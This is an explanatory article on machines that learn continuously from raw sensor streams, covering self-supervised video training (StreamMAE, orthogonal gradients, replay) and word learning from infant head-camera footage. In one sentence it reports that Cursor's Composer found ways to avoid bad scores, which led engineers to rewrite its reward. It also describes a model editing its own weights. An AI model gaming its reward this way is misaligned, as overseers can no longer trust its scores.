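# Open-ended autonomous learning from uncurated sensor streams: feasibility and safety

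## What it means for a machine to learn on its own from raw inputs

In artificial intelligence, research on open-ended autonomous learning from uncurated sensor streams aims to build a machine that keeps learning for as long as it runs and chooses what to learn next. It would learn from video, sound, touch and other signals that nobody has selected, labelled or balanced beforehand. A sensor stream is the continuous, time-ordered data from a camera, microphone or other sensor. Researchers have working versions of several parts of such a machine, but nobody has combined them into a complete learner.

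Suppose, for example, that a household robot spends the day in a flat with its cameras, microphones and the pressure sensors in its fingers switched on. After a few mornings with a new kettle, it expects a click when the water boils. One cupboard door sticks. While the family is out, the robot tries different ways of pulling it, and by the weekend it opens the door with half the force. No engineer chose the door as an exercise or graded the robot's attempts.

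A present-day chatbot works differently, because its network stays the same after its makers train and release it. If a user mentions the sticking door, the chatbot can use the fact for the rest of the conversation or save a note in an external memory, a store of text that it consults later, but neither changes the network. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that such models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. That is true of most products, but no longer all of them.

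### The basic concepts

The chatbot's weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that hold what it has learned, stay fixed. A toy network might have a single weight, $w$, and predict the brightness of a pixel in the next video frame as $w$ times its current brightness. With $w = 0.5$ and a brightness of 10, it predicts 5. The true value is 9, so the training program increases $w$ slightly. If pixels in this video usually fade by a tenth, $w$ ends up near 0.9 after enough corrections. Large models have billions of weights. Even a specialist who saw weights such as −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 would struggle to work out what the model was for, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*.

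Self-supervised learning gets its corrections without human labels. The training program hides part of the data and the network has to fill the gap. For images, a common method is the masked autoencoder, which cuts a picture into patches, hides many of them and scores the network only on the hidden ones; *VideoMAC* (2024), a version for video, hides 75%. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of hidden patches, $I_i$ the true content of patch $i$ and $O_i$ the network's reconstruction, the error is

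$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert I_i - O_i \rVert^2 .$$

A network that keeps this error low on half-hidden bicycles has picked up something about wheels, although nobody ever gave it the word.

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. A robot arm reaches for a cup and gets 1 point if the cup leaves the table and 0 if it doesn't; the program then changes the weights so that the movements that earned the point become more likely. Formally, the learner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that makes the average value of

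$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

as large as possible, where $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the next, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An engineer usually defines the reward. It can also be an intrinsic reward, one that the system computes for itself, for instance for meeting something it failed to predict.

A world model learns to predict what happens next, often given the system's own action. For example, given a picture of a glass near the edge of a table and a planned push to the left, a robot's world model should predict that the glass will end up on the floor, so the robot can discard the plan without breaking anything. Dupoux and colleagues note that the program MuZero learned an internal simulation of Go and of video games good enough to replace the real game. World models for messier environments are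 still being developed.

All these methods normally train on shuffled data. The program draws examples at random from a fixed dataset, so one batch might contain images of a dog, a bridge and a plate of rice, and the correction computed from that batch roughly suits the whole dataset. (Statisticians call the ideal case i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".) A robot's camera supplies images in the order it records them, so consecutive images tend to be similar. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) train networks on video in its original order, and a batch of 512 consecutive frames at 15 frames a second covers about 34 seconds of the same street.

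### What people decide in ordinary training

Most companies keep their training recipes private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the whole of one, down to the data and the intermediate copies of the weights, for a family of language models that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe. It shows how many choices people make before a model learns anything. The table sets their choices beside what it would mean for the household robot to make the same ones. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

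| Decision | What the Olmo 3 team chose | The same decision made by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Which data | A mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion | It turns its camera to the thing it predicts worst |
| Which objective | Text prediction first, then imitation of worked examples, then preferences between answers, then rewards for answers that a program can check | It switches between watching, imitating and practising |
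| Which order | General text, then maths, code and question answering, then long documents | It leaves the cupboard until it can open a drawer |
| When to stop | A token budget for each stage of base training | It drops an exercise that no longer brings improvement |
| What counts as success | A benchmark suite that the team built for the purpose | It judges its own attempts |

Developers select data more heavily than the table suggests. For the predecessor, OLMo 2, the web pages had already been filtered and deduplicated, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that only the top 10% by quality-classifier score then went into training. Success took just as much manual work. Ettinger and colleagues tested their choices on small models first, dropped some benchmark tasks whose results were too noisy to be useful, and at one stage ran two trainings in parallel, merged the results and evaluated them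 to pick the final weights. Training the largest model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That figure covers running the finished recipe but not most of the research behind it.

Learning is autonomous to the degree that the system, rather than its engineers, makes these five decisions. It matters which ones the system makes as well as how many. Dupoux and colleagues arrive at a similar list by studying animals. They find that current systems cannot select their own training data, switch flexibly between ways of learning, or sense how well they are doing, and they sketch a three-part architecture to provide these abilities.

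People write the rules that every program follows, but a machine can still have a part in choosing its training data. A workable test is whether the choice depends on what the machine has learned so far. StreamMAE, the method that Martinović and colleagues propose, trains on the part of each frame where the most pixels have just changed. Given the same candidate regions, it would pick the same one for an untrained network as for an expert one, so the people who wrote the rule made the choice. In active learning, the program selects the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain, so a different model would get different examples. People still design that mechanism, but they do not know in advance which data it will pick.

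The decisions also do not have to pass to the machine in a fixed order. In a preprint by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, summarised in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights had access to those weights and to graded answers on practice maths problems. The model chose which weights to change, tested the edit on itself up to 20 times, and then submitted or withdrew it. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model therefore decided how to change and when to stop, while people had chosen the subject, the practice problems and the measure of success. The result needs caution because no independent replication had turned up by late November 2026, and the three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session also started from the original weights, so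 the gains did not accumulate.

No existing system makes all five decisions over a broad range of activity. Even in the architecture Dupoux and colleagues propose, people would write the overall fitness measure and choose the environments.

### Four properties that often go under one name

Descriptions of machines that learn "like a child" tend to combine four features: input from many senses, uncurated data, learning after release, and self-chosen goals. Existing systems show that each can occur largely without the others.

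Models that combine images with language, such as CLIP and Flamingo, take two kinds of input, although text is not really a sense. Their developers assembled the training data beforehand, chose the objective, and froze the weights when training ended.

StreamMAE comes close to the second. It learns from up to 95 hours of unlabelled video that people filmed while walking through cities, processing the frames in order. Video is its only input, and it has one fixed objective and sets no goals of its own. Even this stream was curated to some extent, since Martinović and colleagues picked 58 public videos and left out a wildlife safari that an earlier collection had included.

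Cursor's coding model, Composer, continues to learn after release. Cursor contrasts this with the usual approach, in which providers train on static datasets or hire labellers and release a new named model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop in which the company collects users' reactions to the model's suggestions, turns them into rewards, updates all the weights, tests the result and deploys it, as often as every five hours. The data come from ordinary use, so they are rawer than a benchmark. But engineers define the reward, and they rewrote it when the model found ways to avoid bad scores. Rapid updating has therefore moved hardly any of the five decisions to the machine. The same is true of a Google Research method described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will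 Announce It*. The method moves what a model picked up during use into its long-term weights in a scheduled offline phase, under training rules that people set.

Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, sets its own goals. A language model proposes each task, and when a skill passes a check, Voyager saves it in a library for reuse. Its weights never change, so it stores everything it learns in external memory. It operates in a single simulated world.

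The household robot would need all four together, and they interact. For example, the robot's choice of goals also determines what data it collects, because deciding to practise on the cupboard settles what its camera will see for the next hour.

### What "open-ended" means

A machine with all four properties might still learn the flat thoroughly in a month and then repeat itself. Requiring the learning to be open-ended rules this out. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used formal definition, which is based on a system's outputs as seen by an observer. The system produces a sequence of outputs $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, called artifacts, which could be designs, proofs, or the successive skills of a robot. The observer uses the outputs up to time $t$ to predict a later one, $X_T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for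 the error of that prediction.

The sequence is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] .$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at time $t$ and choose any later output: somewhere after it comes another that is harder to predict. The sequence is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] ,$$

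so an observer who has seen more of the history predicts the same output better. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. Knowing only Newton's mechanics, the student finds Maxwell's equations hard to foresee and quantum mechanics harder still, yet each paper read makes the next one less of a shock.

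Television static illustrates why the second condition is needed. If each pixel is black or white with equal probability, an observer soon learns the odds, and every pixel from then on carries exactly one bit of surprise. No frame is harder to predict than any other, so plain static already fails the test of novelty, even though it constantly changes.

Suppose someone keeps switching a television to arbitrary new kinds of static. An observer that has learned a channel with 90% white pixels needs about 0.47 bits to encode each pixel. If it then stops learning and the channel changes to 90% black pixels, it needs about 3 bits per pixel. Each switch can bring frames that are harder to predict than those before, so the novelty can continue. But past channels carry no information about the next one, so an observer that has watched a hundred channels predicts a new one no better than an observer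 that has watched two. A robot that sought only surprise could therefore watch such a screen indefinitely without getting better at predicting new channels.

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, kept producing strategies that experts did not foresee but could learn from, so its training was open-ended for them, though an observer who already knew perfect play would have found nothing new in it. A system can also stop being open-ended. AdA, an agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept acquiring new abilities for about a month before the novelty levelled off, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limited variety of tasks and the size of the network. They also conclude that a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for anyone able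 to model that dataset, but concede that periodic retraining on new data and a model's ability to recombine ideas within a conversation both weaken this argument.

Taken literally, the learnability condition requires every additional output to improve every later prediction, so one uninformative week would disqualify a system. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this strictness and suggest a looser version, in which more history fails to help only with some small probability $\delta$. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) use the original formulas to analyze safety but place real systems, such as language models with added memory, on a continuum from static to fully open-ended. For the household robot, the outputs would be the abilities it shows from week to week, and the observers would be the people it lives with. A continuum seems more useful here because one flat offers far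 less variety than AdA's 25 billion tasks.

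## Learning from video in the order it arrives

At 25 frames a second, the household robot's camera would record about two million images a day, most of them nearly identical to the one before. Standard training relies on varied batches and works poorly on such a sequence. In a batch of 512 consecutive frames from the kitchen, nearly every frame produces the same correction to the weights, so the average correction fits the model to that kitchen in that light. The next batch may produce the same correction, and the weights can move a long way in one direction before the robot leaves the room.

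### Early attempts to fix the updates

Researchers measure this repetition by comparing gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the error rises fastest; training moves the weights the opposite way. The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2023) found that successive gradients were strongly correlated on continuous video but not on shuffled video. They trained their networks on 24 hours of footage, shown once and in order, a few frames at a time, to predict what the camera would show up to 0.64 seconds later.

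Carreira and colleagues scored each network twice, on the stream it was learning from and on a second stream with learning switched off. The second score matters because a network can do well on its training stream with very shallow learning. If the lights go out for an hour, for example, a network that always predicts black does well. The researchers also tested a dummy program that repeated the most frequent recent answers without using the video. When the task was to label the objects in the next few frames, this program scored 0.547 on the training stream, against 0.463 for their best streaming method.

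Momentum, a common training technique that adds part of the previous corrections to the current one, made results worse. It smooths out noise in shuffled data, but on a stream it probably amplifies an already over-represented direction. Updating the weights less often improved performance on unfamiliar video but reduced it on the current stream. Without momentum and with less frequent updates, ordered training roughly matched shuffled training that also used one example at a time. But the networks had first trained on shuffled clips in batches of 1,024. Without this pretraining, prediction error on unfamiliar first-person video more than doubled.

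Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, changed the correction itself. Their method subtracts from each new gradient $g_t$ the part that points the same way as $c_{t-1}$, a running average of recent gradients:

$$u_t = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot c_{t-1}}{c_{t-1}\cdot c_{t-1}}\, c_{t-1} .$$

Suppose a network has two weights, the average of recent gradients is $(1, 0)$, and the new gradient is $(0.9, 0.2)$. The program discards the repeated part, $(0.9, 0)$, and updates the weights with $(0, 0.2)$. When the scene doesn't change, almost nothing is left of the gradient, so the weights barely move.

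Han and colleagues tested this on a network that already recognised 74.4% of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They continued training it on a 1-hour-50-minute video of a walk through Venice, in filmed order. With an ordinary optimizer, the part of the program that applies the corrections, accuracy fell to 1.8%. With the orthogonal version, it fell only to 51.8%. A network that started from random weights reached 3.1%.

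### Similarity within a batch and between batches

Reading video in order makes the frames within a batch resemble one another and each batch resemble the next. Martinović and colleagues separated these two effects before they designed StreamMAE.

They first described every frame with a list of numbers $z_i$ of length 1, computed by an existing image network. For a batch of $B$ frames, the similarity within the batch is the average over all pairs of different frames:

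$$\mu_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} z_i \cdot z_j .$$

They measured the similarity between batches by matching each frame with its closest counterpart in the neighbouring batch and averaging the similarity scores. This second number is always high in a sliding window because neighbouring batches overlap. If one batch holds frames 1 to 512 and the next holds frames 2 to 513, they share 511 frames.

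The team then shuffled ImageNet once and read it as a fixed stream, using a window of 512 images that advanced eight at a time. Successive batches were nearly identical (similarity 0.989), but the images within each batch were as varied as in ordinary training (similarity 0.004). The model reached 81.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.5% for ordinary training. In London street video read in order, the similarity within a batch is 0.665.

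ImageNet differs from the London video in much more than order, so a second version of the experiment, which used the same London frames in three orders, is more convincing. The last column gives the score on Cityscapes, a test in which the network labels every pixel of a street photograph as road, car, person and so on. A score of 100 would mean perfect agreement with human annotators.

| Order of the London frames | Similarity within a batch | Similarity between batches | Cityscapes score |
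|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random for every batch | 0.171 | 0.738 | 67.8 |
| Shuffled once, then read as a stream | 0.171 | 0.999 | 68.8 |
| As filmed | 0.665 | 1.000 | 58.2 |

Overlap between batches did no harm here, but near-duplicates within a batch lowered scores by about ten points. The earlier diagnosis also doesn't cover every case. When Martinović and colleagues trained a plain masked autoencoder on the London stream, successive gradients pointed in slightly opposite directions. The orthogonal method made the gradients more alike and lowered the smaller network's Cityscapes score from 61.3 to 58.3, although it raised the larger network's score from 58.2 to 60.6. Switching off momentum also made StreamMAE perform worse. Whether either of these older remedies helps seems to depend on the training method.

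Han and colleagues, however, found that accuracy can fall even when the clips within each batch are varied. They filled each batch with clips from many different videos, then continued the same videos in the next batch, so that neighbouring batches were similar. With masked autoencoders trained on short clips of people handling objects, accuracy at recognising actions fell to 30.3%, from 54.9% with shuffled clips. With clips from the internet, it fell only from 46.3% to 43.5%. Han and colleagues froze the networks before testing them, while Martinović and colleagues retrained theirs on each test, which can hide damage. The evidence that similarity within batches harms learning is strong for still frames but mixed for clips.

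### How StreamMAE works

Given this diagnosis, one possible fix is to make each batch more varied without shuffling the video. By default, the program keeps every sixteenth frame of the London video (3.75 a second) and holds the latest 2,048 in a window covering about nine minutes. The window advances by one frame after each update.

StreamMAE makes a single pass through the video, but its window of recent frames works as a short memory. At each update, the program drops a new random 75% of the frames in the window and trains on the remaining 512. Each frame stays in the window for 2,048 updates and is used in about a quarter of them, so the network trains on it roughly 500 times before it is discarded.

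StreamMAE also chooses where to crop each frame. Two neighbouring frames of a street are almost identical, but the left half of one looks different from the right half of the other. Half the time, StreamMAE draws four candidate regions, each a little under half the width and height of the frame, picks the one with the most recent change, and takes an ordinary random crop inside it. Otherwise, it takes a random crop from the whole frame.

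To measure change, the program divides the frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If $\Omega_p$ is the set of pixels in patch $p$, and $\mathbf{x}_t(h,w)$ holds the red, green and blue values of the pixel at row $h$ and column $w$ of frame $t$, the motion score is

$$m_t(p) = \frac{1}{|\Omega_p|}\sum_{(h,w)\in\Omega_p} \lVert \mathbf{x}_t(h,w) - \mathbf{x}_{t-1}(h,w) \rVert_1 .$$

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences in the three colours. A patch of pavement whose colour values all change by 2 scores 6, and a patch at the edge of a passing bus, where they all change by 40, scores 120. A region's score is the average over its patches. Changing pixels raise the score even if no object has moved, so a flickering sign also scores highly, and so does the whole frame when the person filming turns round.

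The network then reconstructs the crop from a quarter of its patches, like any masked autoencoder. StreamMAE makes this harder by randomly altering the colours of half the crops, so that the network cannot rely on a shade that stays the same for nine minutes, and by skipping some of the network's layers at random during training.

Martinović and colleagues added these parts one at a time. For the smaller of their two networks, dropping frames raised the Cityscapes score from 60.8 to 61.3, the colour changes and skipped layers raised it to 62.6, two-stage cropping to 62.8, and the preference for motion to 63.8. With the larger network and longer video, dropping frames made almost no difference.

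StreamMAE uses time only in its motion score. The network reconstructs still images and never has to predict what happens next, so the method mostly keeps ordered video from harming a technique designed for shuffled images. A robot that should expect the kettle to click would need to learn from the order itself, as the networks of Carreira and colleagues did.

### Results from 12 to 95 hours

The longer runs used the London video followed by more city walks. The table shows results for the larger network, which has about 86 million weights. ADE20K is a pixel-labelling test like Cityscapes, but with a much wider range of scenes. The shuffled ImageNet run had as many updates as the 95-hour run.

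| Training before the test | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 51.0 | 17.5 |
| StreamMAE, 12 hours | 81.1 | 69.0 | 32.7 |
| StreamMAE, 25 hours | 81.6 | 72.5 | 35.0 |
| StreamMAE, 50 hours | 81.9 | 73.8 | 35.6 |
| StreamMAE, 95 hours | 82.0 | 74.0 | 36.5 |
| Shuffled ImageNet | 82.5 | 75.2 | 39.8 |

The ImageNet column is a weak measure of what the network learned from video, because the test includes retraining on labelled photographs, and even a network with no earlier training reaches 78.5%. Scores in the other two columns rise clearly with more video, though on Cityscapes most of the gain comes early. Going from 12 to 25 hours adds 3.5 points there, and from 50 to 95 adds 0.2. New places help more than repetition. Four passes over the London walk give 71.7 on Cityscapes, compared with 73.8 for 50 hours of different cities. Using more frames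 per second from the same walk made the result worse.

Trained on the same 12 hours of London video, StreamMAE roughly matched shuffled training, scoring 69.0 against 67.8 on Cityscapes and 32.7 against 32.9 on ADE20K. It also roughly matched shuffled training on footage from kitchens, dashboard cameras and 70 hours of one student's daily life. This is an advance on the 3.1% that Han and colleagues got from random weights, even allowing for the different tests. But the shuffled networks were trained without StreamMAE's extra colour changes and special cropping, which might have helped them too. The experiments therefore show that ordered training can match shuffled training when only the ordered training gets these additions.

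The approach may work less well for larger networks. After 95 hours, the smaller network beats its ImageNet-trained counterpart on both pixel-labelling tests, while the larger one trails its counterpart by 1.2 points on Cityscapes and 3.3 on ADE20K. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both networks are tiny compared with current commercial models, but a gap that widened with size would matter a great deal.

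StreamMAE also needs a batch. Martinović and colleagues consider learning from one frame at a time too restrictive, and they tested how short a batch could be. Cutting the video per update from 136 seconds to 34 lowered the Cityscapes score from 73.6 to 72.2, which seems a tolerable loss for a robot. The computing demand is harder to meet. Training on the 12-hour walk took about eight hours, which is faster than the video plays, but it used two data-centre processors, which a household robot could not easily carry.

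### Keeping a sample of the past

Replay stores old frames and mixes them with new ones to make batches more varied. In its simplest form it wastes space, because a store filled from slow-moving video holds many near-identical frames. *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) proposes a store that, when full, discards the frame most similar to another stored frame. This reduces a hundred views of one hallway to a few and keeps the only view of a balcony.

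*Memory Storyboard* (Yang and Ren, 2025) organises the stored frames by event. A short-term memory holds the most recent part of the stream. The program divides this part into segments averaging three minutes, choosing boundaries that make the frames within each segment as similar as possible. A larger long-term memory keeps a random sample of the whole stream so far. A typical batch of 512 frames has 64 from the short-term memory and 448 from the long-term memory.

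The segments also correct a flaw in contrastive learning, which trains a network to describe two altered copies of one image alike and different images differently. When frames are near-duplicates, this teaches the network to describe two views of the same sink differently, which can be damaging. In a test by Martinović and colleagues, one contrastive network trained in order on the London walk did worse on ImageNet than a network with no earlier training. Memory Storyboard instead trains the network to describe frames from the same event alike.

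Yang and Ren tested Memory Storyboard on 221 hours of video from a child's head-mounted camera, with room to store 50,000 frames, or 0.27% of the total. On a task with 100 categories of photograph, contrastive training without replay reached 5.8%. The best version of Memory Storyboard, which used SimSiam as its basic method, reached 41.5%, close to the 44.0% of the best shuffled method. Shuffled training with SimSiam reached 29.0%, but it had no event segments to learn from.

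Memory Storyboard and StreamMAE are hard to rank. When Martinović and colleagues ran both on the London walk, Memory Storyboard scored 49.2 on Cityscapes and StreamMAE 63.8. However, they had replaced the type of network that Yang and Ren used, and they caution that they did not tune the method exhaustively. Replay also needs more memory when a method relies on it more heavily. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes BabyCL, a successor to Memory Storyboard that learns to match words with pictures from similar footage. Its visual memory has room for 60% of the stream, and it picks the right picture out of four 43.4% of the time, compared with 57.3% for shuffled training.

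### How uncurated these streams are

Papers in this field use "uncurated" loosely. In *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the word to describe their problem, but they train mainly on one chosen 65-minute walk through Zurich, with distances estimated by a network that others had already trained.

StreamMAE's video is partly uncurated. Nobody labelled the frames, balanced the scenes or removed dull stretches from the London walk. But someone planned a route through a city worth watching and kept moving, so new buildings, people and vehicles came into view every few seconds. A household robot might instead spend eight hours facing a dark kitchen. The 95-hour stream also joins 58 videos in an order the team set, and each join brings a sudden change of scene that a single camera would rarely record. Carreira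 and colleagues had to join clips too, because they knew of no public recording that ran for days. Half of the first-person videos in their stream were shorter than nine minutes.

A narrow range of experience may be less of an obstacle than the lack of variety from one moment to the next. *Unique Lives, Shared World* (2025) describes networks that each learned from up to 38 hours of one person's video. The networks developed similar representations of spatial layout, which were useful for estimating distances. They also performed about as well as networks trained on an equal amount of varied web video. These results concern geometry rather than object recognition, and the researchers assembled the 20 video collections themselves.

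People also adjusted StreamMAE to each kind of footage, using 3.75 frames a second for the city walks, 2.5 for the kitchens, 4 for the dashboard cameras and 1 for the student's daily life. For the student, they also cut the number of candidate regions from four to two, because the program kept selecting the same spots whenever he stayed in one place. A household robot would have to make such adjustments itself several times a day, since a frame rate that suits a walk through London would fill its window with nearly identical frames in an empty hallway.

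## Combining senses that only loosely agree

The household robot can't learn from video alone that the thing it sees steaming every morning is called a kettle. It would have to link what it sees with what it hears, and a family's talk often doesn't describe what is in view. Someone says "careful, the kettle's hot" and then, still standing beside it, "did you find your shoes?" *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning* (2020), which describes the first model of infant word learning to use raw head-camera video, calls this the classic puzzle of the field. A learner who hears a new word has no direct way of knowing which of the things in view it refers to, if any.

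### How networks link pictures and words

Contrastive training can bring together the descriptions of an image and its sentence, just as it does for two altered copies of one image. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each sentence. For a batch of $N$ pairs, where $v_i$ describes image $i$ and $u_i$ its sentence, the error is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)} ,$$

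averaged with the same expression for choosing an image given a sentence. The fraction is the probability that the network gives to the right sentence when it has to choose among all the sentences in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how sharply it chooses. Suppose a batch has only two sentences and $\tau$ is 0.07. If a picture of the kettle has a similarity of 0.5 with "careful, the kettle's hot" and 0.4 with "did you find your shoes?", the first sentence gets a probability of about 0.81, and training pushes that higher.

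The program cannot check whether the words and picture in a pair match. If someone asks about the shoes while the camera faces the kettle, the same formula pulls "shoes" towards the picture of the kettle.

Generative training, in which the network receives an image and predicts the accompanying text word by word, has a different weakness. The network can reduce its error by learning more about language without using the image. The image helps with prediction when the text describes it, but after "did you find your", "shoes" is a reasonable guess whatever the camera shows.

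Poorly matched pairs of words and images still carry some information, because a kettle should be in view slightly more often when people mention it. Suppose the robot hears "kettle" 40 times and a kettle is in view for 6 of them. If a kettle is in view for a tenth of the day anyway, chance would give 4, with a typical variation of about 2, so the extra sightings could easily be chance. After 4,000 hearings at the same rates, the count would be 600 against an expected 400, with a typical variation of only 19. In principle, the robot can therefore learn common words from such data, but it may never hear rare words often enough to learn them.

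### Measuring how well speech matches the view

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, measured how loose the match is in ordinary life. Their main source was BabyView, a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras worn by about 30 babies and young children. The version they used has 863 hours of video and 673 hours of speech.

An existing image-and-text model first scores how similar each frame is to the words spoken at that moment. The researchers then shuffle the words among the frames and score them again. If $v_i$ describes the frame, $c_i$ the words that go with it and $\pi$ a random reordering, this gives two distributions of scores:

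$$P \sim \{\cos(c_i, v_i)\}, \qquad Q \sim \{\cos(c_{\pi(i)}, v_i)\} .$$

The alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them. With $M$ as an equal mixture of $P$ and $Q$, and $H$ as entropy in bits, it is

$$\mathcal{A} = \mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q) .$$

The result, between 0 and 1, is the average amount of information, in bits, that one similarity score gives about whether a pair is genuine or shuffled. At 0, the scores of genuine pairs have the same distribution as those of shuffled pairs.

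Infant video scored 0.012, and Ego4D, a collection of first-person video from adults, scored 0.017. Instructional videos, in which people usually explain what they are doing, scored 0.193, and photographs with written captions scored 0.916. These numbers mean that someone judging from one similarity score whether a pair was genuine could be right at most 56% of the time for infant video, about 75% for instructional video and 99% for captioned photographs, compared with 50% by random guessing.

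The low values may partly be due to the scoring model, which learned from web images and so may give a low score to a blurred frame of a table leg even when someone is talking about the table. A newer model that also accepts short clips gave 0.059 for infant video and 0.043 for adult video, reversing their order. But instructional video rose to 0.418 and captioned images to 0.969, so the large gap remains.

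### What models learn from loosely matched data

Lin and colleagues trained the same networks on each of the four collections. They used similar amounts of data from each: about 1.1 million words, 4 million images and 400,000 to 500,000 image–text pairs. Each network first learned from images or text alone, then learned to connect the two by either the contrastive or the generative method.

To test the models, the team built Machine-DevBench, a set of more than 3,700 trials based on research with young children. In a vocabulary trial, the model is given a written word, such as "dog", and must choose between a picture of a dog and one of a cat. Other trials test whether it can distinguish sentences such as "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog". Guessing gives 50% accuracy. An image generator made the pictures in photographic and cartoon styles. All the words appear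 in all four collections, so no model failed just because a word was missing from its training data.

| Training data | Alignment | Contrastive, words (%) | Contrastive, sentences (%) | Contrastive, overall (%) | Generative, overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant video | 0.012 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 50.5 |
| Adult first-person video | 0.017 | 50.2 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 60.6 | 51.6 | 56.1 | 51.5 |
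| Captioned images | 0.916 | 68.8 | 64.1 | 66.5 | 61.9 |

The 53.6% for infant video is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Among the ten tasks, the lowest score was 44.7%, for distinguishing "a red car and a blue truck" from "a blue car and a red truck", and the highest was 63.5%, for counting. A large version of CLIP trained on web data scored 78.8% on the whole test, and an off-the-shelf generative model scored 93.4%.

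These collections differ in more than alignment, since captioned photographs also look more like the test pictures than a baby's view does. To control for this difference, Lin and colleagues kept the same captioned images and the same words but gave a growing share of the images the wrong captions.

| Share of captions shuffled | Contrastive, overall (%) | Generative, overall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.5 | 61.9 |
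| 25% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| 50% | 64.6 | 55.3 |
| 75% | 61.2 | 50.9 |
| 100% | 48.8 | 49.4 |

Accuracy falls as the mismatch grows, which is strong evidence that alignment itself matters. But contrastive training tolerates a lot of mismatch. A model trained with three in four captions wrong still beats one trained by the same method on instructional video. This is because random errors largely cancel out, while the correct captions consistently push the model in the same direction. Errors in a home may cancel less well because they can repeat. If a family always discusses school over breakfast, for example, the learner will keep hearing "homework" while seeing toast.

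Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. Their networks were small, and larger ones might do better. They also paired each sentence with single frames, although people often speak about something that has just left the view or is about to enter it. The models worked from automatic transcripts, so they did not have to find words in sound. Before training, the team had also removed the babies' own babble and the utterances transcribed with the lowest confidence, so the models nearly failed even on partly curated data.

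### Learning words from one child's recordings

An earlier experiment had suggested that models could learn much more from such data. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues trained a contrastive model called CVCL on 61 hours of video from one of the three children in SAYCam, an older head-camera collection that follows children from 6 to 32 months. They tested it on 22 common categories, such as ball, car and kitchen. Given a word and four frames from the child's videos, CVCL picked the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

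The result from one child could have depended on which child was chosen. To test this, Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, used a speech-recognition program to transcribe about 500 hours of SAYCam and trained separate models for all three children. On the same four-way choice, with 41 categories, the best models reached 51%, 49% and 43% accuracy. Vong and Lake suggest that the lowest score arose because that child often wore the camera while both parents discussed something out of view. That fits the results of Lin and colleagues well.

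Vong and Lake also checked whether their model had only memorised the videos. For the child in the 2024 study, a model trained on the original set of videos, with automatic transcripts, reached 56.9% on the old test. One trained on entirely different videos of the same child reached 57.1%, so the model had learned something that carried over to new recordings. Training on about 3.5 times as much data raised accuracy only to 63.2%. The test itself may limit scores, because even CLIP reached only 66.7% on it and struggled with words such as "floor" and "hand".

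Infant video supports word learning in one test and almost none in the other because the second test is harder. Vong and Lake use frequent words, frames from the child's own surroundings and randomly drawn wrong answers, so the choice may be between a ball and a kitchen. Machine-DevBench includes words that occur only once in training, uses pictures of unfamiliar objects and requires choices such as fork versus spoon. A model that has linked "ball" to the red ball on one rug can do well on the first test and fail the second.

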